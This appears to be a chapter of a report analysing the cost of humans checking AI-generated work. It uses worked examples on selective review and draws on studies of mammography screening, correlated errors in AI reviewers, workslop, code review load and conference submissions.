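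Firms also don't know how much testing of human oversight will satisfy a regulator. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe a choice between simple checklists, which may not work, and experiments with the people who will oversee the system, which take far more resources. A checklist can confirm that a reviewer has a stop button, but it takes an experiment to find out whether the reviewer notices when to press it, and the result may not carry over to another workplace.

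## Reviewing only some outputs and using AI to review the rest

Even if an AI system makes too many errors to go unchecked, a firm may be able to predict where they will occur. Under selective review, people check only the outputs that are most likely to be wrong or would do the most harm if wrong. For example, an analyst's firm might check every brief about a foreign company and send out most of the others unread.

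### How selective review works

The firm gives each output a score for how likely it is to be wrong. The score might come from the AI system's stated confidence, from a second model or from a simple rule, such as whether the source document was a scan. The firm then sets a threshold, and people check every output that scores above it. The others go out unchecked, except for a random sample that someone audits to see how many errors are getting through. The firm lowers the threshold if the audits find too many errors and can raise it if they find very few.

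Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, and each check takes 10 minutes. Checking everything takes 10,000 minutes. If the firm checks only the riskiest 300, and those contain 40 of the errors, it spends 3,000 minutes and misses 10 errors. This saves 7,000 minutes compared with full review, so selective review is better if each missed error leads to less than 700 minutes of lost time. It is better than no review if each error leads to more than 75 minutes of lost time, because the 3,000 minutes of checking catch 40 errors.

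These figures assume that reviewers catch every error in the outputs they check. If they catch only 80%, 18 errors escape under selective review and 10 under full review. The difference falls to 8, which raises the break-even to 875 minutes. Imperfect reviewing therefore strengthens the case for selective review, even though more wrong outputs reach clients under both approaches. Reviewers may also catch a larger share of the errors in the flagged outputs than in the whole pile, because errors are more common among the flagged outputs (13%) and people find errors more reliably when they are more common.

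If some errors would lose the firm more time than others, it should rank outputs by the chance of an error multiplied by the time that error would lose. A 10-minute check is worthwhile for a 1% chance of losing 2,000 minutes, but not for a 10% chance of losing 50.

The saving depends on how well the score ranks the outputs. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong output scores higher than a randomly chosen right one. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table below keeps the 300 checks and assumes that the scores of right and wrong outputs follow bell curves of equal width:

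| AUC | Errors among the flagged 300 | Escaped errors | Break-even against full review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15 | 35 | 200 minutes |
| 0.6 | 21 | 29 | 240 minutes |
| 0.7 | 28 | 22 | 330 minutes |
| 0.85 | 40 | 10 | 700 minutes |
| 0.9 | 44 | 6 | 1,200 minutes |

With an AUC of 0.5, selective review is never the best choice. The firm should check every output if an error loses the firm more than 200 minutes, and none if it loses less.

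A firm should set the review threshold on one batch of outputs and measure how many errors escape review on another. Suppose a pilot of 100 outputs contains five errors, all among the 20 highest-scoring outputs. Checking only those 20 would have caught every error in the pilot, but an error in the next batch might rank 45th and be missed.

The random audit is meant to catch errors that the score can't predict. If nobody told the AI about the firm's convention for operating margins, it will report just as much confidence in the briefs that break it, and reviewers who see only flagged briefs may never find out. In the example, auditing a tenth of the 700 unflagged outputs takes 700 minutes and catches one of the 10 escaped errors on average. The saving and the number of escaped errors both fall by a tenth, so the break-even stays at 700 minutes. But the audit has about a 35% chance of finding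 no errors, so the firm should combine audit results from several batches before it moves the threshold.

How much selective review saves also depends on the alternative. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates the review of payments in SNAP, the US food-benefit programme. It compares ordinary review of high-risk categories of cases with a combination of that review and checks on cases flagged by AI. Where both approaches reached the target error rate, ordinary review alone cost a median of 8.0 times as much as the combination if a flag took 2.5 minutes to check, and 4.2 times as much if it took 10 minutes. In a separate run with more effective ordinary checks, which succeeded 90% of the time, ordinary review alone cost 2.5 times as much. No agency has recorded these savings, but the simulation shows that such estimates depend heavily on how quickly and effectively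 people are assumed to check cases.

### Ahuja's results on financial documents

Ahuja measured how much review a firm could skip on the six kinds of financial document work described earlier while keeping errors to at most 1% of items. The idea comes from selective classification, in which a model answers only the cases it can handle within a target error rate. The share it answers is called its coverage. Ahuja uses coverage to set a human review budget, which is how much of the output people must still check.

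Each of the four models did the work in three setups, producing 5,093 scored items. In the first, the model just did the task. In the second, it also had to cite a source passage for each item, state its confidence and decline to answer when the document didn't support an answer. The third added a second pass in which the model reread its work against the source and corrected it. Ahuja assumed that reviewers would first check the items the model was least confident about. He set the threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half.

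| Setup | Items right before review | Share people must review | Combinations that stayed within 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 96.2% | 100% | 20 of 20 |
| Citations and confidence | 94.8% | 49% | 17 of 20 |
| Citations, confidence and self-check | 94.8% | 44% | 16 of 20 |

The plain setup requires full review because reviewers have no way to decide what to skip. Asking the models for citations and confidence didn't make them more accurate, but it halved the share of outputs that needed review. The worked example had a similar error rate but required checking only 30%. The models' confidence was a weaker guide to what to check, with an average AUC of 0.63.

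The self-check setup reviewed only 44% of outputs. With hindsight, the smallest share that would have kept errors within 1% was 47%, which suggests that some of the thresholds were too lax. Ahuja describes self-checking as the only setup that broke the limit, but the setup without it also did so in three combinations out of 20, compared with four for self-checking, and that difference is too small to matter. A firm relying on either setup would have let through too many errors about one time in six.

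Setting thresholds with hindsight also makes the burden look lighter. For the setup with citations and confidence, the burden comes out at 40% instead of 49%. Ahuja's headline figure, that hindsight understates the burden by a factor of 2.7, applies only to the plain setup, which had no confidence score to set a threshold on.

The averages combine tasks with very different results. Every model in every setup copied fixed fields out of fund documents without an error. On summaries of long filings, the AUC was 0.52, so a reviewer would gain almost nothing by starting with the least confident claims. The summary test was also lenient, because it checked only whether the cited passages appeared in the filing, not whether the summary was good. Selective review therefore seems to help least with the work that takes longest to check.

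### The Swedish mammography trial

A much larger test comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) used AI to decide which mammograms needed a second reader. The radiologists read X-rays, not AI output, so the trial shows how well an AI score can direct human attention, but not how long checking AI work takes.

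The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes the AI-supported procedure. The AI system, Transpara, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 and above, they could also see the AI's marks on suspicious areas, after first looking without them.

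*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the reading workload and the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the interval cancers, which screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. Interval cancers are the trial's closest measure of errors that escape review.

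| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers per woman screened. They recalled 83 more women, and 76 more of the recalled women had cancer, so there were only 7 more false alarms. The interval-cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the result shows that AI-supported screening was not unacceptably worse, but it doesn't show that AI reduced interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers might never have harmed the patient.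 Early cancers that had not spread into surrounding tissue, which sometimes never do, rose from 45 to 68.

Nobody measured the time saved. Lång and colleagues assumed a rate of 50 readings an hour, at which 48,444 fewer readings would save about 970 hours. Looking at the AI's scores and marks may slow radiologists down, but the remaining readings would have to take 79% longer to cancel the saving.

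The score worked well partly because cancer is rare and the AI was good at ranking. In an interim analysis of the first 80,000 women, 7% of the examinations in the AI group scored 10, and these contained 208 of the 244 cancers that screening found. The more than 30,000 examinations that scored 7 or below contained six cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports an AUC of 0.93 for a newer version, counting cancers found at screening or afterwards. That is far above the 0.63 for the models' confidence in Ahuja's study.

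The ranking was much worse for the cancers that radiologists missed. The version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of cancers found at screening but only 45.0% of interval cancers. For the newer version, the figures were 93.5% and 44.5%. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because many interval cancers are not visible at the time of screening. But a firm that judges its score only by the errors its reviewers caught will likewise overrate how well the score finds the errors they missed.

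Screening had other advantages that few offices share. A radiologist still read every image, so the AI removed only second readings. Most firms have one reviewer and would be removing the only check. Most missed cancers eventually appear in cancer registries, but a firm may never learn that a brief was wrong. All the images came from one type of machine, and 15 of the 16 radiologists had more than two years' experience in breast imaging. Lång and colleagues also warn that radiologists could come to rely too much on the AI. Because the AI both allocated the readings and marked suspicious areas, the trial can't show how much each contributed to the improvement.

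Other prospective studies support using AI in screening, but they used it differently. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that the ScreenTrustCAD trial detected about as many cancers when AI replaced one of two radiologists. With AI alone, detection was 2% lower. The review calculates a pooled result for these trials and MASAI but advises against using it, because the trials were designed to answer different questions.

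### AI reviewers and the errors they share

Firms can also have AI do the checking. This works best when the reviewer can compare the output with a source, as in Lijo's experiment, where the AI reviewer missed errors only in lines it didn't look up.

AI reviewers do much worse when there is nothing to look up. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) used 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6 (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors such as wrong facts, inconsistencies and missing features. Two fresh reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors. One review by that model and one by a model from another developer found 56.7%. The reviewing models are older than today's best, which may catch more.

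The mixed pair may have done better because its second model was a stronger reviewer, rather than simply a different model. Two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model in the study, were not significantly worse than the mixed pair, and a lightweight outside model did no better than the original model reviewing its own work. Asking the same model to review the work again in the same session doesn't seem to help either. In an earlier experiment by Song, a second review of this kind produced 62% more false alarms without finding more errors.

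An AI reviewer adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the system it checks. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for this. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that two models accept, and let ρ (the Greek letter rho) be the correlation between their mistakes:

share of false claims both accept = p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁)) × √(p₂ × (1 − p₂))

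Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%. If their mistakes are unrelated, 0.5% of false claims get past both. If the better model makes only mistakes that the other also makes, 5% get past both. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models with publicly available weights and found an average correlation of 0.25 between their written answers. At that correlation, 2.1% of false claims in this example would get past both models, about four times as many as if their mistakes were unrelated. The models all judged the same fixed claims, and the correlation may be higher when one model reviews another's writing.

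A model from a different family helps less than one might expect. When the researchers read the models' judgements from their internal activity, pairing across families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly when the activity was read another way. In the example with error rates of 10% and 5%, the same fall in correlation would reduce shared mistakes from 2.9% to 2.2%. Halving the better model's error rate while the correlation stayed at 0.36 would reduce them to 1.9%. A firm choosing an AI reviewer should therefore probably look for accuracy first and a different developer second.

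You can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of opposite claims, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error. But this method can miss other shared errors. For example, if both models accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and also accept the true claim in six of those 10, the contradictions reveal only six shared errors. The other four look the same as correct agreement.

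The researchers also trained a detector to take the claims that both models accepted and rank them by how likely they were to be false. It had an AUC of 0.82 on kinds of claims it had seen in training, but only 0.64 to 0.66 on new datasets. A firm would have to test such a detector on its own work before using it for selective review.

Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more highly correlated errors, as did models from the same developer. Better AI reviewers will make fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes are more likely to match those of the system they check.

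This also limits schemes in which a cheap AI judge handles the easy cases and sends the uncertain ones to a more expensive judge. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared general language models with a cheaper kind of AI judge on work graded against a rubric. The language models repeated nearly all of the cheaper judge's confident errors, even when set to reason at length, so combining the two gained little. Those errors would not reach the second judge anyway, because the cheap judge sends it only low-confidence cases.

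### Judging open-ended work

AI reviewers are weakest where nobody can look up the right answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could judge AI safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers considered each proposal, first alone and then in pairs, and could revise their scores after discussion. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points above the other.

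Other researchers agreed with the preferred proposal an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the others ranged down to about 41%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Because there were so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. Fable 5 was therefore only narrowly better than chance, and the other models were not clearly different from chance. These included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

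Baig and colleagues identified two reasons for the poor results. Some models changed their stated probabilities by as much as 25 percentage points when the proposals appeared in the opposite order. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points, but on only 18 pairs. Longer reasoning raised Fable 5's accuracy from 48% to 60%, but no other model improved in both versions of the test.

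If an AI reviewer ranked a firm's outputs only as well as Fable 5 ranked these proposals, its AUC would be about 0.6. In the table above, the 300 flagged outputs would then contain 21 of the 50 errors, compared with 15 if the firm had picked them at random. The true figure could be lower, because the benchmark includes only pairs in which a researcher saw a clear difference.

People are not reliable judges of this kind of work either. Researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before discussion and filtering. A firm that replaced a human reviewer with AI on ordinary proposals would struggle to tell whether its reviews had become worse. The benchmark also measures agreement with researchers, not whether the preferred proposals led to better research.

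A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models in *TASTE* had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and another hour to discuss them, or about 10 minutes per proposal. With more time, they might well have agreed more, but the human review would also have been more expensive.

If an experiment or a later event shows which outputs were right, a firm can check whether an AI reviewer's scores are good enough for selective review. For most proposals, strategies and legal arguments, the firm can only compare the scores with other people's opinions.

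## Checking work passed on to other people

When nobody at a firm checks an output, the people who receive it have to check it or trust it. In Lijo's example, the analyst who sends out an AI-drafted brief unchecked saves 28 minutes. If five colleagues each spend ten minutes comparing its figures with the filings, they lose 50 minutes in total, leaving the group 22 minutes worse off.

In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 187 respondents (18.9%) described AI as moving work to the recipient rather than removing it. They had to verify claims, cut unnecessary text or redo work because the sender had skipped checking and editing. Some colleagues answered a question by putting it to an AI system and sending back the reply, which the person asking could have done themselves. A note asking the recipient to check the AI's work didn't help, and one respondent compared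 it to "subcontracting the work to ME". Another said they would be on guard for any future work from such a colleague, so one careless document can add checking time to later ones, including good ones.

It has also become harder to tell which documents need a close look. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) argues that the roughness of a research paper once gave reviewers some idea of the effort behind it, but AI makes every manuscript look professional. Many senders also hide their use of AI. In Lockey and Gillespie's survey of 32,352 workers in 47 countries, 61% had avoided revealing when they used AI, and 55% had passed off AI-generated material as their own.

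### When volume outgrows the reviewers

Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, gives a formula for what happens when AI increases the number of outputs but not the number of people who can check them. Let G be the number of outputs, κ (the Greek letter kappa) the human time needed to check each one, and V the time reviewers have. A machine can do a share m of the checking, however many outputs arrive. Then

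share checked = m + (1 − m) × V ÷ (κ × G)

up to a maximum of 100%. The fraction V ÷ (κ × G) is the part of the human checking that reviewers have time for.

In Gan's example, a machine can do 20% of the checking (m = 0.2), and reviewers have time for half of the rest. This would describe a team that received 100 outputs a week, each needing half an hour of human checking, and had 25 hours of reviewers' time. The share checked is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%. If the number of outputs doubles, reviewers have time for only a quarter of the human checking, and the share falls to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25, or 40%. The number of unchecked outputs triples, from 40 to 120. To get back to 60%, the team would need another 25 hours of reviewing a week, or a machine that could do 47% of the checking. If a machine could do all the checking, the share would stay at 100% whatever the volume.

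The formula treats each output as either checked or not, but busy reviewers can also check everything less thoroughly. In the search model, where finding an error takes five minutes on average, reviewers who spend ten minutes on each of 100 drafts with a 10% error rate miss about 1.4 errors. If the number of drafts doubles but the reviewers' hours stay the same, they can spend five minutes on each draft and miss about 7.4 errors, or spend ten minutes on half of the drafts, ignore the rest, and miss about 11.4. Quick checks of everything are the better response, unless the reviewers can tell which drafts are risky. Either way, the number of missed errors rises much faster than the number of drafts.

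### Code review at a large software company

Programmers have long reviewed one another's work before merging it, so code review is a good place to see how extra output affects the people who check it. At one company that told its engineers to double their output with AI, the review load rose accordingly. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) studied a large multinational software company where developers have ready access to AI. They interviewed 24 developers, most of whom they chose for their heavy review loads, and then surveyed a random sample of developers who had recently commented on code. They received 2,590 usable responses, a rate of 9%. The median respondent spent six to ten hours a week reviewing.

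In the survey, 71% agreed that their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. This is partly welcome, because AI tools remove many small faults before a person reads the code, which leaves the reviewer free to ask whether the change is a good idea. But reviewers also have more design questions to consider. Of those surveyed, 44% agreed that code authors discuss designs with them less in advance, and 20% disagreed, so a reviewer may first see a design when the code for it is already finished.

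Newman and colleagues asked developers who had worked before AI-assisted programming which problems had become more or less common since:

| Problem | More common | Less common |
|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 60% | 13% |
| The author could not explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| The reviewer felt pressure to go faster | 42% | 13% |
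| The code was subtly wrong | 40% | 26% |
| The change lacked evidence of adequate testing | 34% | 34% |
| The author's revisions did not address the comments | 24% | 31% |
| The description lacked needed context | 20% | 47% |

AI seems to have helped with descriptions of code changes, because it writes them readily, but it also seems to have made large changes and unexplained code more common. Some developers interviewed simply passed review comments on to their AI agent and sent back its output, so the reviewer was in effect instructing the agent. Others wanted a quick sign-off. One developer said, "They want an approval, they don't want a review." Another used to review code lightly when it came from colleagues who usually got things right, but now checked every change as closely as an intern's, because it was impossible to tell how carefully the author had looked at it.

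More than half of respondents (56%) said it had become harder to keep up with the volume and pace of reviews, while 22% said it had become easier. Developers who used AI to review reported slightly more difficulty than those who didn't, although 78% of respondents thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% thought it had made them faster. The most likely explanation is that people with too much to review turn to AI for help. AI can also speed up each review while the total work grows. If it cuts the human time per change by 30% but the number of changes doubles, reviewers still have 40% more work. The comparison is also limited because 82% of respondents already used AI to review, which left few non-users.

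Newman and colleagues also asked which remedies, other than AI review itself, had helped most:

| Remedy | Had used it or seen it used | Put it among the two most helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own change before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
| Authors explain their intent and decisions | 36% | 26% |
| The team documents unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% |
| Management encourages or rewards reviewing | 27% | 16% |
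| Changes must be ready before anyone reviews them | 41% | 15% |
| The system blocks changes that are too large or complex | 18% | 11% |

The last column is skewed towards remedies that many people had come across. Of the developers who knew of a block on oversized changes, roughly six in ten put it among the two most helpful remedies, a share nearly as high as for self-review and far higher than for a readiness rule. Since large changes were also the most widely reported problem, such blocks may deserve wider use.

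All of these results are perceptions. Nobody measured whether the remedies saved time or caught more faults, and developers had to remember what reviewing was like before AI. Developers who review a lot also seem to have more trouble than most. The interviewees complained of repeated mistakes and of authors who ignored their comments, whereas survey respondents said both had become less common.

### Workslop

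In other kinds of office work, the best-known evidence is a survey of "workslop", AI-generated work that looks finished but does little to advance the task. Stanford University researchers ran the survey with BetterUp, described by Axios as a leadership coaching platform (*AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds*, 2025). According to BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it's costing millions*, 40% of 1,150 full-time US desk workers had received workslop in the previous month. BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop* adds that 53% admitted to sending it at least some of the time, and that recipients spent an average of 1 hour 56 minutes dealing with each instance. BetterUp puts the cost at $186 a month for each affected employee, or about $9 million a year for a firm of 10,000 people with 40% affected.

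Most of that cost would exist without AI. Alex Liebscher, a researcher at BetterUp, told the journalist Katie Jacobs that the nearly two hours recipients spent was only about 20 minutes more than they would have needed if the sender hadn't used AI. On that basis, AI accounts for about 17% of the cost, or $1.5 million of the $9 million. The estimate also leaves out the time the sender saved. If the sender saves more than 20 minutes and only one colleague has to deal with the result, the two save time overall.

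BetterUp says the $9 million is a minimum because it excludes damaged relationships and staff turnover. That may be right for bad work in general, but the figure probably overstates the cost of AI. BetterUp also has a commercial interest in a large figure, because it offers to help firms build the habits that prevent workslop. It reports that trust within teams reduces workslop by 61%, but a survey that questions people only once can't show that trust is the cause.

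*Workslop*, an academic paper, reports that 38% of 962 US desk workers had received workslop and lost about 3.4 hours a month to it, and that 52.7% had sent some. People were more likely to send it if they trusted AI highly, had little say over how they used it, or worked for an organisation that encouraged AI use. The figures are so close to BetterUp's that the paper probably analyses much the same responses, so it shouldn't count as a replication.

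The survey's numbers cast doubt on Fortune's (2025) suggestion that workslop may explain why companies see so little productivity from AI. Affected workers lose nearly two hours per instance and 3.4 hours a month, so they receive about 1.8 instances a month. If AI adds 20 minutes to each, an affected worker loses about 35 minutes a month because of AI, and the average worker about 13. The 20 minutes is a guess by recipients about work they never saw, but the true figure would have to be many times larger to explain disappointing returns across whole companies.

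A survey at JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, comes closer to an independent check. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) reports that 55% of the 299 employees who answered had handled material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated, and spent a mean of 1.6 hours a week on it. Over a month, that is about twice the figure in *Workslop*. But it covers good material as well as bad, and includes time that the same material would have taken if a person had written it. Team leads were more likely than others to have handled such material (73% against 50%) but reported no more benefit from AI.

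In the same survey, technical staff who described how they had lost time with coding agents reported saving a median of nine hours in the week. That figure excludes time spent on colleagues' AI material, but as a rough comparison, subtracting 1.6 hours for it would leave most of the saving. These are people's own estimates, though, and in METR's first trial developers believed AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

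### Courts, volunteer projects and conferences

A court has to read what the parties file, unlike a manager, who can ask for fewer reports. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited six cases ChatGPT had invented. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public list of similar incidents around the world, which passed 500 entries in late 2025. The list understates the total because it can include only inventions that somebody caught.

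Invented citations are among the easier faults to find by machine, so *AI Debt* proposes automated citation tests. Such tests raise m in Gan's formula. They can confirm that a case exists and contains the quotation, but a judge or an opposing lawyer still has to read the case to find out whether it supports the argument. As AI systems invent fewer cases, more of the remaining faults will probably be real cases that don't support the argument.

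Volunteers who maintain open-source software have less time to give than courts do, and strangers can send them any number of changes and bug reports. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026), which analyses developers' discussions of AI slop, describes authors who save time but leave extra work to reviewers. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project behind the data-transfer tool curl, reported in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that about a fifth of the security reports curl had received that year were AI slop, and only about 5% of all reports described a real vulnerability. Each report took three or four people at least half an hour. At that rate, the team spent at least 30 person-hours for every real vulnerability it learned of. Newer models may well produce better reports, but those take time too, because someone has to confirm and fix the problems they describe.

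Many projects at first avoided this work by merging AI-written code unread. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that more than half of the AI-written changes that a sample of public projects merged in mid-2025 had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written changes. But for 40.1% of AI agents' changes, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had set the agent to work, compared with 21.5% for human-written changes. If that counts as authors checking their own work rather than as review, the share of AI-written changes without review is considerably higher.

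Academic conferences depend on volunteers as well. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions for each of the two editions before 2027. In November 2026, the public list for the 2027 edition showed 1,665. If the committee had just enough time for 800 papers and could automate none of the work, Gan's formula implies that it could properly review 48% of the 1,665. Computer-checked proofs would help with correctness, which is only part of the problem. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee complains that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them.

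Conferences can recruit more reviewers, often from among the authors. Gan found that ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, has kept to about four reviews per paper since 2021 despite its growth. But the reviews have become shorter since their length peaked in 2022, and reviewers report less confidence in them. This looks like the thinner checking described above, although shorter reviews aren't always worse, and Gan's data don't show that AI caused the change. *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers* (2025) describes how reviewers become frustrated when they suspect that an author has made little effort.

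### Returning the cost to the sender

Requiring authors to check their work first makes the most sense when many people will read it. Suppose four reviewers each spend three hours on a paper. If every author first spends two hours checking, the total time falls if more than one author in six decides not to submit as a result. If a code change has one reviewer who needs half an hour, a ten-minute check by the author must save a third of the reviewer's time to break even. Both calculations leave out the benefit of catching faults, which strengthens the case for checking first.

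Reviewers can't easily tell whether an author checked the work before passing it on. One engineering manager interviewed by Newman and colleagues asks staff to run an AI reviewer before they submit a change, then runs the same review again to see whether they did. STOC requires a video in which an author explains the work. The video takes the author some time to make but a reviewer only a few minutes to watch, and it tests understanding, which was the committee's main concern. A well-rehearsed author could still explain a proof they couldn't have found or corrected. An author's own AI review also has limits because, as Newman and colleagues point out, authors and reviewers look at a change from different perspectives.

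Limits on submissions are easier to enforce. STOC allows each author five papers, which makes prolific authors choose their best. But STOC received 1,665 submissions even with that limit, so the limit didn't bring the volume back to 800. Most researchers wouldn't have submitted more than five papers anyway, and a lower limit would also turn away good work. In software, limiting the size of each change is probably better than limiting the number of changes, because authors can split their work into pieces that are easier to review.

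Charging for review discourages weak submissions and can also pay for more reviewers, which neither of the other measures does. A flat fee is the same for good and bad work, and is hardest on people with little money. A deposit refunded on acceptance targets weak work better. With a $100 deposit, an author whose paper has a 60% chance of acceptance expects to lose $40, and one whose paper has a 5% chance expects to lose $95. Either sum might be too small to deter a wealthy laboratory. Charging is riskier for volunteer projects because they need outside contributions, but they can stop paying for submissions, as curl did when it ended its cash rewards for security reports in January 2026.

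Fines for invented citations fall only on careless senders. If looking up six citations takes $150 of a lawyer's time, it is worth doing whenever the chance of a $5,000 fine is above 3%. Some lawyers still don't do it, which suggests that they trust the AI too much to see a risk. A larger fine would do little to change that unless they heard about it first.

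## How oversight changes as deployments mature

People also change how they check AI work without any rule or fine, because they get used to working with AI. If checking takes less time after a year than it did at the start, the models may have improved, the users may have become more skilled, the organisation may have redesigned the work, or people may simply be checking less. The first three are clear gains in efficiency, but less checking is a gain only if people were checking too much before.

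Timesheets can't show which of these causes apply. In the search model, if 10% of an analyst's drafts contain an error, finding one takes five minutes on average, and missing one wastes ten hours, the analyst should check each draft for about 12 minutes. The table shows four ways of cutting that to six or seven minutes. The last column adds up the time spent on checking and repair and the time lost to escaped errors.

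| What changed | Checking time | Escaped errors per 1,000 drafts | Total minutes per draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 12.3 minutes | 8.5 | 18.3 |
| A better model errs in 3% of drafts | 6.3 minutes | 8.5 | 11.6 |
| A skilled user gets errors down to 5% and finds them in 3 minutes | 6.9 minutes | 5.1 | 10.4 |
| Linked sources let anyone find an error in 2 minutes | 6.8 minutes | 3.4 | 9.8 |
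| The analyst stops checking sooner | 6.3 minutes | 28 | 24.0 |

If the model hasn't improved, the analyst who stops checking sooner saves six minutes but loses almost 12 to extra errors. But once the model has improved, continuing to check for 12 minutes wastes about two and a half minutes a draft, so checking less can be the right response to better AI. To tell whether a reduction in checking was justified, someone has to count the errors that checking missed, and few studies of long-running deployments have done so.

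### A company that tried to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double their productivity with AI within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company paid for unlimited use of Cursor and Claude Code, and many of its projects were new. The paper therefore describes its results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

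The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The main estimates use the 564 developers who were active in at least three months. According to the tools' logs, 451 of them adopted AI and 113 never did. Comparing these two groups directly would have been misleading, because early adopters already produced far more pull requests before they had AI.

The researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and adjusted for the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed. If a developer's output rises by 30% while those colleagues' output rises by 10%, the estimated effect is 1.30 ÷ 1.10, or an increase of about 18%. Economists call this a staggered difference-in-differences design, "staggered" because people start at different times.

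The method assumes that, without AI, everyone's output would have changed by the same proportion. Trends before adoption were similar, which supports the assumption but can't prove it. For example, a developer might have decided to work harder in the same month they started using AI.

Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, so the company reached its target in the tenth month. To find out how much of this came from each developer's own use of AI, He and colleagues fitted a model that can be written as

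log(monthly pull requests) = developer's usual level + month effect + 0.11 × (1 if using AI) + 0.025 × log(1 + lines AI has written for them so far)

The 0.11 corresponds to a rise of about 12% when someone starts using AI. At the company's level of use in April 2026, the two AI terms add up to 0.38, which multiplies output by 1.46. Doubling the lines AI has written for a developer is associated with only about 1.7% more pull requests.

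Productive developers accumulate AI-written lines faster, so this pattern may not be a learning curve. The heaviest-using quarter of adopters roughly tripled their output while the lightest users gained nothing, but heavy use could be a result of high output as well as a cause. The size of the effect also depends on the method. A single average over all months gave an estimate of 22%. Two stricter methods, which never use people who already have AI as the comparison group, gave 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero.

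The rest of the company's increase came in early 2026 and occurred among both AI users and non-users. It might have come from better models, AI reviewers, or something unrelated to AI. He and colleagues conclude that AI multiplied the company's output by between 1.5 and 2.09.

The study also tested whether AI users' lead over non-users grew after each of three new Claude models came out, and found no clear sign that it did. By the last release, only 36 developers had a month without recorded AI use, so the test could easily have missed an effect. The study therefore can't separate the effect of better models from that of more skilled users.

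Developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and new features and bug fixes grew at least as fast as routine maintenance. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. The study measured output, not time, so it can't show how many hours AI saved once checking and repair are subtracted.

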